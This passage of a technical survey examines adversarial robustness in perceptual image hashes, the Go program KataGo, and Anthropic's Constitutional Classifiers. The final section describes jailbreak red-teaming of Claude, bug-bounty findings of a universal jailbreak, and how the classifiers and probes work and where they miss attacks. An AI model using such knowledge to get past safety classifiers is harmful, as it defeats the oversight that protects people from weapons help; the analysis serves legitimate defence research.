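After training, Yang and colleagues verify evasion and collision resistance separately. For evasion resistance, they work forwards from the image, calculating the range of hashes that any permitted change could produce. They then check that the furthest point in that range is within Δ of the original hash. In the toy network, an input of 0.5 gives an output of 12 and the range is 0 to 48, so the furthest point is 36 away. The certificate would hold for any Δ of 36 or more.

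The check for collision resistance works backwards from hashes to images. It takes all the hashes within Δ of an image's own hash and calculates a region that contains every image that could produce one of them. If the regions for two test images do not overlap, no image in the range searched can match both.

The backward calculation is so demanding that it was run only on a four-layer network for MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel handwritten digits. The search covered only images within 96/255 of each original.

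### Certificates and measured attacks

At a training budget of 8/255, CertPHash had a certified no-evasion rate of 100% and a certified no-collision rate of 95%, compared with 0.01% and 0% for AdvPHash. AdvPHash is a baseline that uses the same evasion and collision losses but gets its perturbations from PGD instead of a verifier. The 100% figure comes from a model that imitates PhotoDNA on everyday photographs from the COCO collection, reduced to 64 pixels square, and the 95% figure comes from a different model that imitates PDQ on the digits.

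AdvPHash's 0.01% means that the verifier could almost never prove that evasion was impossible, not that attackers can evade the hash 99.99% of the time. Yang and colleagues also attacked all the models with PGD, and those results should be read alongside the certificates.

| | Ordinary training | AdvPHash | CertPHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Photographs** | | | |
| Certified no-evasion rate at 8/255 | 0% | 0.01% | 100% |
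| Evasion attacks that succeeded | 89.24% | 68.80% | 1.01% |
| Collision attacks that succeeded | 89.75% | 21.73% | 18.69% |
| **Digits** | | | |
| Certified no-evasion rate at 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 99.90% |
| Evasion attacks that succeeded | 99.12% | 19.60% | 0% |
| Certified no-collision rate | 0% | 0% | 95.41% |
| Collision attacks that succeeded | 100% | 56.99% | 21.36% |

On the digits, AdvPHash has no evasion certificates, yet four-fifths of the attacks on it failed, even though they were stronger than the ones it had trained on. Yang and colleagues set an ℓ2 budget large enough to defeat the ordinary model nearly every time. In the attacks on AdvPHash, the largest change to any one value averaged 9 to 28 steps out of 255, depending on the test. AdvPHash's failure rate against changes within 8/255 is therefore unknown, but probably lower than the table shows.

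Even so, CertPHash did better in every measured comparison. The advantage was large for evasion but only three points for collisions between photographs. Adversarial training also let the verifier prove more at smaller budgets. At 4/255 on photographs, the certified no-evasion rate was 0% with ordinary training and 40.66% for AdvPHash.

The 95% no-collision rate needs more caution, because the certificate appears not to rule out the usual collision attack. Attackers forced collisions on the same kind of model in 21.36% of attempts, and their largest pixel change averaged about 13/255. The verifier searched up to 96/255, so a certificate against all such attacks should have kept the rate near 5%. The likely reason for the gap is that the verifier looks for an image that could match both test images, whereas an attacker needs an altered image that matches only the target. The search also stops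 at 96/255 from the target, and an unrelated digit usually differs from the target by more than that in some pixels.

Certified training was slightly faster than adversarial training. On photographs it took 5.9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 6.5 hours for AdvPHash and 1.2 hours for ordinary training. PGD needs many passes through the network for each batch, while computing a bound needs few.

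### DualShield

A platform that already uses a hash may be unable or unwilling to retrain it. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed DualShield, which leaves the model unchanged and adds two defences around it.

The first is randomised smoothing. When someone uploads a picture, the platform adds random noise to the upload and to the reference image, compares the noisy copies with the ordinary hash, and repeats this many times. The majority result decides whether the two match. A small change to the upload only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, so it can only slightly change the share that match. If at least a share p of the noisy comparisons match, no change to the upload with an ℓ2 norm below

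R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the majority. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.977 becomes about 2. With σ = 0.10, as in the tests, these shares give radii of 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

The true share is unknown, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from 5,000 noisy comparisons and use a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence for each pair. The certificate is therefore statistical, unlike CertPHash's. If all 5,000 comparisons match, the lower limit is 0.9986 and the radius is 0.2993, the highest the test allows. Seven of the eight hashes averaged exactly that. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum only to about 0.36. The certified radius of about 0.3 therefore depends more on the noise level and the sample size than on differences between the hashes.

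The second defence, publication-time hardening, alters each reference image before publication. The platform changes each colour value by at most 16/255, using 200 gradient steps to find a version whose hash stays close to those of its near-copies and far from those of unrelated images. Each step includes a short attack. Adversarial training adjusts the model's weights to resist such attacks, whereas this method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

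The tests covered eight hashes, including NeuralHash, DINOHash and two CertPHash models. The figures below are averages over all eight, and the attack figures are also averaged over three budgets.

| | No defence | Smoothing only | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack success | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| Black-box attack success | 20.6% | 18.0% | 1.3% |
| Certified ℓ2 radius | – | 0.252 | 0.299 |

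### How large the attacks were

The ℓ2 budgets of 40, 90 and 180 are hard to interpret without the size of the images. Each image had 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value changes by the same amount a, the ℓ2 norm is a × √786,432, or about 887a. A budget of 40 therefore allows an average change of 0.045, which is 11.5 steps out of 255. (The average here is the root mean square.)

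| ℓ2 budget | Average change, in steps out of 255 | White-box success, all eight hashes | NeuralHash | SimDINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11.5 | 0.09% | 0% | 0.7% |
| 90 | 25.9 | 4.6% | 1.7% | 32.0% |
| 180 | 51.8 | 30.8% | 60.0% | 98.3% |

The damage to the pictures confirms that the values did not run from 0 to 255. Undefended images attacked with a budget of 180 scored only 0.17 on a standard similarity index, on which identical pictures score 1. If the values had run from 0 to 255, that budget would have changed each by only a fifth of a step, which nobody could see.

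DualShield's results at 40 and 90 are impressive for changes this large, but the certificate covers much smaller changes. The certified radius is a norm of 0.2993. Spread evenly over the whole picture, that is 0.09 of one step per value, and a stored image can only change in whole steps. An attacker who stayed within the radius could change about 5,800 of the 786,432 values by one step each. Changing all of them by one step gives a norm of about 3.5, nearly twelve times the radius. Ordinary recompression can also easily exceed the radius.

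The evidence that DualShield works in practice therefore depends on how strong the attacks in the tests were. Sun and colleagues call their white-box attack adaptive, but the procedure they describe optimises the picture against the hash and then runs the noisy vote on the result. They do not describe averaging the attack's gradients over many noisy copies, which is the usual way to attack a randomised defence and would be a harder test.

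Some hashes also became easier to evade without any optimisation. With DualShield, white-box attacks on SSCD, a copy-detection hash, succeeded only 3.3% of the time. However, cropping a picture to 90% of its width and height evaded detection in 79.3% of cases, up from 2.0% without the defence, and rotating it by two degrees did so in 69.0%. The crop's success rate against NeuralHash rose from 0% to 26.7%, while the two CertPHash models were almost unaffected.

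### Images already in circulation

Hardening helps only if everyone who might copy a picture starts from the altered version. Once the original has spread, a platform cannot change the copies people already have. It could alter the reference on its own list, but the attacker would start from the unaltered picture. Sun and colleagues did not test this case because they assume the attacker can obtain only the hardened image.

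Scanning for known child sexual abuse material falls into this category, because investigators add images to the lists after finding them in circulation. That leaves only smoothing, and an average of 43.8% of white-box attacks still succeeded against it. For NeuralHash, the rates at the three budgets were 43.7%, 76.0% and 94.3%.

A scanner normally needs only one hash per listed image, so organisations can share lists without sharing the images. Smoothing compares noisy copies of the listed image too, so the platform would need either the image itself or hashes of its noisy copies. In the tests, each decision used 100 noisy comparisons and each certificate another 5,000.

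DualShield better suits photographers or companies that run image generators, because they control the first release of each picture. They would have to accept some visible change to their pictures. Pictures hardened for DINOHash scored 0.70 on the similarity index, compared with 0.99 for CertPHash's imitation of PDQ.

### The hash that matched every pair

That imitation of PDQ, which Sun and colleagues call C-PDQ, resisted evasion best in the comparison. With DualShield, no white-box attack, black-box attack or mild edit succeeded against it. But it also matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated images, with or without DualShield, so its resistance to evasion should not count in DualShield's favour. Leaving it out raises the average white-box success rate from 11.8% to 13.5%.

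The match threshold does not explain the result. Sun and colleagues allowed 51 of 256 bits (20%) to differ, while Yang and colleagues use a threshold of 90 for PDQ. If every pair is within 51 bits, every pair is also within 90, so the developers' threshold would have produced the same result.

Low resolution is not a sufficient explanation either. CertPHash models take small inputs, so the 512-pixel test images had to be shrunk. But the other CertPHash model, which imitates PhotoDNA and also takes small inputs, matched only 5.9% of unrelated pairs. PDQ itself reduces every image to a coarse pattern of light and dark and still separates photographs well. (A 5.9% rate is itself far too high for scanning, since a list of 100 images would produce about six false matches per upload.)

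A more likely cause is that C-PDQ's bits hardly vary from one photograph to another. Jiang, Sun and colleagues measured this in *RD-PHash* using entropy, which is 1 for a bit that is 0 and 1 equally often, and 0 for a bit that never changes. On 1,000 COCO photographs, PDQ averaged 1.00, while two versions of C-PDQ averaged 0.50 and, with a larger training budget, 0.43. The team overlaps with DualShield's and was promoting a rival method, but the measurement is simple to repeat.

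Those figures imply that two unrelated photographs differ in only about 16% to 25% of their bits, or 41 to 64 out of 256, depending on how the entropy is distributed. This is close to the threshold of 51 bits, which would explain a very high rate of false matches, though not necessarily 100%.

The training images may be the underlying problem. Yang and colleagues trained the PDQ model in the CertPHash paper on handwritten digits, and the only trained models they name in their instructions for reproducing the results imitate PhotoDNA on photographs. Sun and colleagues do not say whether they used the digit model or trained a new one. If they used the digit model, it had not been trained on photographs, and if they trained a new one, the anti-collision loss failed to keep different images more than 90 bits apart, which is its purpose.

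CertPHash's measure of ordinary performance could easily miss such a failure. Yang and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for the PhotoDNA imitation on photographs, against 0.93 for PhotoDNA itself. ROC-AUC is the probability that a genuine copy's hash is closer to the original's than an unrelated image's hash is. If copies always differed by 5 bits and unrelated images by 40, the ROC-AUC would be 1, but unrelated images would still match at a threshold of 51.

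### Room for both kinds of resistance

A perceptual hash can prevent both evasion and collisions if unrelated images have hashes that are far enough apart. Suppose an attacker can flip at most M bits within the budget. Evasion is impossible if M is no larger than the threshold Δ. A collision between two images whose hashes differ by d bits is impossible if d − M is larger than Δ. The table applies these conditions to a 256-bit hash.

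| Typical difference between unrelated images | Match threshold | Largest M that prevents evasion | Largest M that prevents collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 90 | 90 | 37 |
| 128 bits | 51 | 51 | 76 |
| 48 bits (similar to C-PDQ) | 51 | 51 | None, since the images already match |

In the second row, a hash that never changes by more than 51 bits resists both attacks for a typical pair. In the third row, no amount of stability helps. Making a hash more stable by letting its bits vary less reduces both M and d, but evasion tests detect only the drop in M.

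CertPHash's own experiments show milder signs of this. Without the anti-collision loss, the false-match rate was high. Applying up to five random edits to each training image, instead of up to two, raised false matches from zero to between 4% and 10%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the outputs had become too similar.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the same conflict in classifiers. A model is excessively sensitive if its answer changes when an edit to the input leaves the content alone, and excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when an edit alters the content. In a perceptual hash, excessive sensitivity leads to evasion and excessive invariance leads to false matches.

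Tramèr and colleagues argue that choosing a perturbation budget forces a trade-off between two kinds of error. For any image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would make a person label it differently. Because norms measure visual similarity only roughly, some changes larger than ε* leave the content intact. A model trained with a budget below ε* may still be fooled by those larger, harmless changes. If the budget is above ε*, the model has to ignore a change that alters the content. A distance measure that always matched human judgement would remove the trade-off, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself.

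Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a certified classifier of handwritten digits. Its developers had proved that it kept the original label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that limit so that they resembled different digits, and asked 40 people to label the results. The model agreed with people 63% of the time on 100 digits altered automatically, and 12% of the time on 50 altered by hand. The proof was correct, but for many images it guaranteed a label that was no longer right.

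The budget of 0.4 is much larger than CertPHash's 8/255. Unrelated photographs differ by far more than 8/255, so the argument does not imply that a hash trained at that budget must match them. But a hash has to make finer distinctions than a digit classifier, since two portraits of different people count as different images. Its ε* could be small for such pairs, and a certificate that covered the difference between them would guarantee a false match.

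They also found that excessive invariance, unlike robustness, extends well beyond the training budget, which is closer to what happened with C-PDQ. A digit classifier trained at 0.2 was worse than an undefended one at detecting real changes of 0.3 or more. Without DualShield, C-PDQ was so invariant that it matched every unrelated pair, yet attackers using large budgets also evaded it 94.7% of the time.

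A hash can be made more stable without losing its ability to tell images apart. PDQ turns frequency measurements into bits by comparing each with a cut-off, and most of the measurements are so close to the cut-off that a small change flips the bit. Jiang and colleagues mix the measurements with a fixed random rotation, which moves most of them further from the cut-off. In their tests, attackers could flip up to 71% fewer bits, while the average entropy stayed at 1.00. The method involves no training and provides no certificate, and the researchers did not test it against deliberate collisions.

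## The Go program KataGo

KataGo plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. Its neural network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position, as a classifier assigns probabilities to labels, and a second output estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches ahead from the most promising moves. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and recent versions are stronger than any human with only 64 visits.

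An attacker changes the input to KataGo's network by making legal moves, so there is no perturbation budget, and an attack succeeds if the attacker wins the game. KataGo's developer, David Wu, added adversarial training to later versions after researchers published an attack. Other researchers then trained new attackers against those versions and recorded how much computation each side used, measured in days of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics processor (GPU-days).

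### An attacker that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. The program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights or compute gradients, which amounts to black-box access with unlimited queries. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak ones, and learned only from its own moves.

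Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early while behind on points. It worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a hand-written rule about when to pass stopped it completely. They then ran the same procedure against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. The second attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about a tenth of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, a setting at which each move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

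This attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by luring it into building a group of stones that closes into a large ring, then capturing the ring. A group is captured when it has no liberties, which are empty points next to it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. A human in KataGo's position could capture the attacker's stones inside the ring first.

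Wu offered an explanation in the discussion below *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. An easy way for such a network to count liberties is to add them up from stone to stone along the group. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring it can count the same liberties several times. Large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, so ordinary training does little to teach the network a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. In his tests, editing a position to break the ring usually removed the error.

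### Adversarial training in the official versions

In mid-December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more such positions. Nobody had to label the positions, because KataGo trains by playing itself, and the search and the final result of each game supply the correct answers.

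The change worked well against the original attacker. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 version beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search and in all 50 games at 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues resumed training the attacker against the newer versions, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, did the same to two later versions.

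| KataGo version | GPU-days to train or adapt the attacker | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no adversarial training | 2,223 (from scratch) | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Between the last two versions, Wu added positions to the training data from the attacker that had beaten the December version. That attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The next attacker built a bigger, more oblong ring and won 75% of its games.

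The May 2024 version had received 4.7 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 one, yet adapting an attacker to it took about a quarter of the computation. This doesn't prove that KataGo had become easier to attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the attacker of December 2023 was slow to train because it had a long training schedule and happened to learn a narrow variant that was hard to improve. The later attacker did better even against the December version at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games to the earlier attacker's 27%. Still, these figures give no evidence that the extra adversarial training made the next attack require more computation.

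Training on rings also gave no protection against a different kind of mistake. Another attacker beat the December version in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo's network failed to account for a rule against repeating earlier board positions, which barred it from recapturing. This attacker used 6% as much computation as KataGo's training. It was less dangerous than the cyclic attackers because its win rate dropped sharply with more search. After Wu added its positions to the training games, the attacker lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 version.

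### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method relied on people to collect positions, and it devoted only a tiny share of training to them. Tseng and colleagues automated the loop and gave the attacks far more weight. They started with the undefended network of June 2022 and the original cyclic attacker, and each round went as follows:

1. Train the defender, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stops rising.
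2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker against it, increasing the defender's search as the attacker improves.

| Round | Defender, GPU-days | Attacker, GPU-days | Most search the attacker trained against (visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
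| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Overall, finding the next attack took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist a known attacker. This is the reverse of the usual worry that defence takes more computation than attack, but a defender who trains this way needs the computation for both.

Attacks took more compute after the early rounds, though the increase was not steady. The first attacker needed 238 GPU-days to reach 1,024 visits, while the ninth needed 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512 visits. The comparison is rough because the ninth had to win more of its games before moving on to the higher search levels. The researchers also later thought they could have saved about 420 of the GPU-days counted for the fourth attacker.

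The attackers of rounds 5, 6 and 8 were weak. Tseng and colleagues think it more likely that these attackers got stuck on poor strategies, or that their training ended too soon, than that the defenders had become very robust by then. The ninth attacker beat all nine defenders, even at 4,096 visits.

Each defender usually beat all the earlier attackers when it had at least 16 visits. The spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues, by contrast, repeatedly lost what it had learned earlier and alternated between two levels of performance. KataGo's defenders avoided this because their training data still included the games from every previous round. Even so, they rarely won every game against attackers that play very badly.

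### New attackers against the final defender

No defender trained against the ninth attacker, so its results show how the final defender performs against a new opponent. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers without access to the defenders from earlier rounds. One started from the finished original attacker, and the other from an early version of it that had not yet learned to use rings.

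| Attacker | Total GPU-days | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 7,337 | – | 59% | 42% |
| From the early version | 1,401 | 81% | 4% | – |
| From the finished original | 2,434 | 91% | 5% | – |

The totals include the training of each attacker's predecessors. The last attacker needed only 211 GPU-days beyond the original. The paper's introduction gives the ninth attacker's win rate as 90% without the search level, so the table is a better guide.

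Repeating the adversarial training therefore gave some protection at high levels of search but very little at low ones. At 256 visits, the attacker from the early version was winning more than 60% of its games after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the undefended network. The nine rounds had added about 6,600 GPU-days to the defender's computation, counting the original attacker and the eight that followed it. At 4,096 visits, neither of the two separately trained attackers won more than 5% of its games, and both had stopped improving.

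It is hard to say how long that protection would last. The ninth attacker's 42% at 65,536 visits shows that the final defender still has weaknesses at high search, although this attacker had the benefit of all the earlier rounds. Attackers can also improve suddenly. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked against high search.

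The final defender was also a slightly weaker player. At 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network beat it in 66% of games, though both are far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go partly because clean and robust performance don't fundamentally conflict in it, since a perfect player would have both. Their defender still lost some strength, a loss they had been willing to accept.

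### Robustness to variants

All nine attackers in the series captured rings. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it. A person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat the rest, but each defender had to learn the next variant from new examples.

Some robustness carried over to new attackers. The attacker trained against the official December 2023 version won only 5% of games against the final defender, which had not trained against it. The ninth attacker won 36% of games against the December version at 4,096 visits. Nine rounds of varied attacks thus seem to have given broader protection than the official run's collected positions, though resistance to the December attacker improved up to the fourth defender and then levelled off.

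Humans can also use the variants. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the May 2024 attacker's games and then used its strategy without assistance to beat the December version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

If Wu's explanation was right, a network that can pass information across the whole board in one step might not have the weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training one such network, a vision transformer, from scratch for 563 GPU-days, without adversarial training. At 65,536 visits it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

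The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Even this low rate is remarkable, because the attacker loses to amateurs. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Its training used more than four times as much computation in total as the transformer's, so this result doesn't show that the attack took little computation.

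The transformer made the same kind of error even on an 11 × 11 board. In one position that Black should win, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. Replacing one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 1.7%, which was correct. Convolution alone therefore cannot explain the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might avoid it. The other half of Wu's explanation, that large rings are too rare in self-play, fits both kinds of network.

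### More rounds or more varied attackers

Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute. Tseng and colleagues also suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might be sufficient, because defending against each known attack takes so little compute. Their experiment does not rule this out, because in several of the middle rounds the defender trained against attackers that could beat it only when it used very little search, and it may have learned little from them.

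Adversarial training is difficult here because the attack has so many variants. Rings can differ in size, in their liberties and in whether the stones inside can survive, and these features combine in many ways. An attacker that has found one winning variant gains nothing by finding another. At the average compute per attacker in the nine rounds, training 100 attackers would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than the entire training of the May 2024 version. Adding rounds is therefore a poor plan unless attacks take much less compute to find or the network begins to generalise from fewer of them. Tseng and colleagues recommend work on finding attacks with less compute, and on training methods that use a varied population of opponents.

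Results from other games in 2025 are mixed. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that new forms of adversarial training produced players that scored well against two types of attack. This is encouraging for training against varied attackers, but the game was far simpler than Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that retraining players against a fixed set of attackers in multi-player games was a poor defence, and that robustness collapsed against different numbers of retrained attackers.

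KataGo's training site announced the first official release with transformer support in July 2026, and in August it announced that the main run was switching to transformers for its training games. The 2024 experiment suggests that the new architecture will not remove the weakness by itself. But the official run has included cyclic positions in its training since 2022, and the experimental transformer never trained on them, so the combination could do better than either change alone. Testing this would require training a new attacker against the new networks.

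## Anthropic's classifiers for harmful requests

Someone trying to get dangerous help from a chatbot has even more freedom than KataGo's opponents, because no rules limit what a user can type. Anthropic trains its Claude language models to refuse such requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, still get harmful answers. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A novice would need many correct answers to build a weapon, so a trick that works on one question is much less useful.

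*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that leaves Claude unchanged and adds two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt, and the output classifier checks Claude's response as Claude writes it. Either can stop the exchange.

### From written rules to training examples

The training data starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic then builds the classifiers as follows:

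1. A language model without safety training writes requests on the listed topics, with harmful and harmless responses.
2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Automated tools translate and paraphrase the examples and apply known jailbreak techniques to them, singly and in combination.
4. For some versions, a language model also reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks.
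5. Anthropic fine-tunes Claude models on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

To cover a new danger, the developers edit the list and generate the data again.

The output classifier has to judge unfinished text. After each token (a word or part of a word) it gives a score between 0 and 1, and it stops the response if the score passes a threshold. The training label, however, applies to the whole response. Sharma and colleagues therefore train on a mixture of the current score s_t and the highest score so far:

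p_t = (1 − ω) s_t + ω max(s_1, …, s_t)

Suppose three successive tokens in a harmful response get scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. With ω = 1, training uses 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 instead, so the drop at the third token does not increase the loss. This matches real use, where the system would already have stopped the response at 0.7. Training on the running maximum alone can be unstable, so ω starts at 0 and rises gradually to 1.

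### How far this is adversarial training

The classifiers train on correctly labelled attacks, but the search for those attacks is much weaker than projected gradient descent, because a text generator applies known techniques whether or not the result fools the current classifier. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safety training, but this tests the attack against the language model, not the classifier. Steps 3 and 4 are therefore closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training, a difference that mattered for malware detectors and may matter here.

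Reworded requests also have no perturbation budget. They only have to keep the original meaning, which Sharma and colleagues checked in their test data by comparing the answers to the original and reworded versions. Preserving the meaning keeps the labels correct, as a small ε does for images, but it does not limit the size of the change. Without such a limit, nobody can certify that the classifier resists every permitted rewording.

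The cycle of testing and retraining is slower and partly manual. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to update the constitution when tests reveal a weakness. In their clearest example of training on a classifier's own mistakes, they found harmless topics that one version wrongly refused, added them to the permitted list and retrained. Later training data also appears to have included human attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested some classifiers only on attacks from people whose exchanges had never been used for training, which implies that other people's exchanges had been.

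Anthropic had also tried a method closer to ordinary adversarial training, fine-tuning the language model itself on successful attacks. According to Sharma and colleagues, the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from prose to code, so they turned to classifiers separate from the model.

Training on automatically generated attacks improved the classifiers that human testers attacked, but Sharma and colleagues left these attacks out of a later system for detecting chemical weapons requests. They did so because the generator's supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics, which made the labels unreliable. The paper's best-known figures for refusals and compute come from the later system, so they do not measure the effect of training on automatically generated attacks.

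### A tested prototype and a usable update

The 2025 paper reports its main human test and its deployment costs for different systems.

| | Prototype | Updated system |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden field | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Main test | People trying to break it | A fixed set of automated attacks |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points above Claude alone |
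| Added compute | – | 23.7% |

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part. They knew the system's architecture and tried to get it to answer ten CBRN questions, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

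None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Nine answered more than six. When the answers had to match the unrestricted model's detail, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues think the best-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading. One report seemed to succeed completely, but a software error had let some text through after the output classifier flagged it.

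Partial protection could still be valuable if a project has many steps. In an illustrative calculation, Sharma and colleagues give a user of an unrestricted model a 95% chance of completing each step. With the classifiers, they estimate a chance of about 77%, based on the success of their best tester. The chance of completing all 50 steps of a project then falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million. The calculation probably exaggerates the benefit, because it treats the steps as independent and ignores that a real user could ask again after a failure.

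The test with human attackers is strong evidence about a system that was too restrictive to release. The updated system was usable, but its main test was easier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with only its safety training, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The test included techniques absent from the training data, but the attacks could not adapt to this system's answers. Sharma and colleagues also chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own dataset, which would make the classifiers look more effective than they are if that dataset included the test attacks.

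A second comparison used a tenth of the prompts from the human test. They succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Updated classifiers for the same field did better still while refusing only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. But the testers had written these prompts to attack the prototype, so the results are weak evidence of how the updated classifiers would perform against people attacking them directly.

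Anthropic says that participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reported flaws, later found a universal jailbreak. The bounty was probably the public challenge that followed the paper, because the paper reports no universal jailbreak from the invited testers.

### Refusing harmless requests

The 0.38-point increase represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The sampling error is large, and the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55 points.

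People who ask about chemistry are blocked more often than the average over all traffic suggests. The updated classifiers blocked 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry exam set and 26% from a much harder one. In ordinary users' chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the total. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless requests at the same detection rate, but they require more compute.

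### The 2026 successor

In further tests, Anthropic found that some responses are recognisably harmful only when read together with the request, which the output classifier in the 2025 design never saw. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response in the context of the whole conversation. This needed more compute, so they also reduced the amount of traffic the large classifier has to read.

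In Anthropic's two-stage version, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but does not cause a refusal, so the first stage can have a low threshold for flagging. The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. In the paper's example, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

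The probe has the same labelling problem as the earlier output classifier, because a harmful exchange may begin with harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues smooth its scores over 16 tokens and weight the training error at each position in proportion to exp(z/τ). z is the smoothed score before conversion to a probability, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1, a harmless opening that scores −3 and a harmful passage that scores +3 get weights of about 0.05 and 20. The opening adds almost nothing to the total error, so training does not push the probe to flag it. In a harmless exchange, any confident false alarm gets a high weight, so training penalises it heavily.

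The final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, they miss fewer attacks together than either does alone.

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack all four systems. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets a system to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

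| System | Vulnerabilities / queries | Relative added compute | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 / 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 / 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

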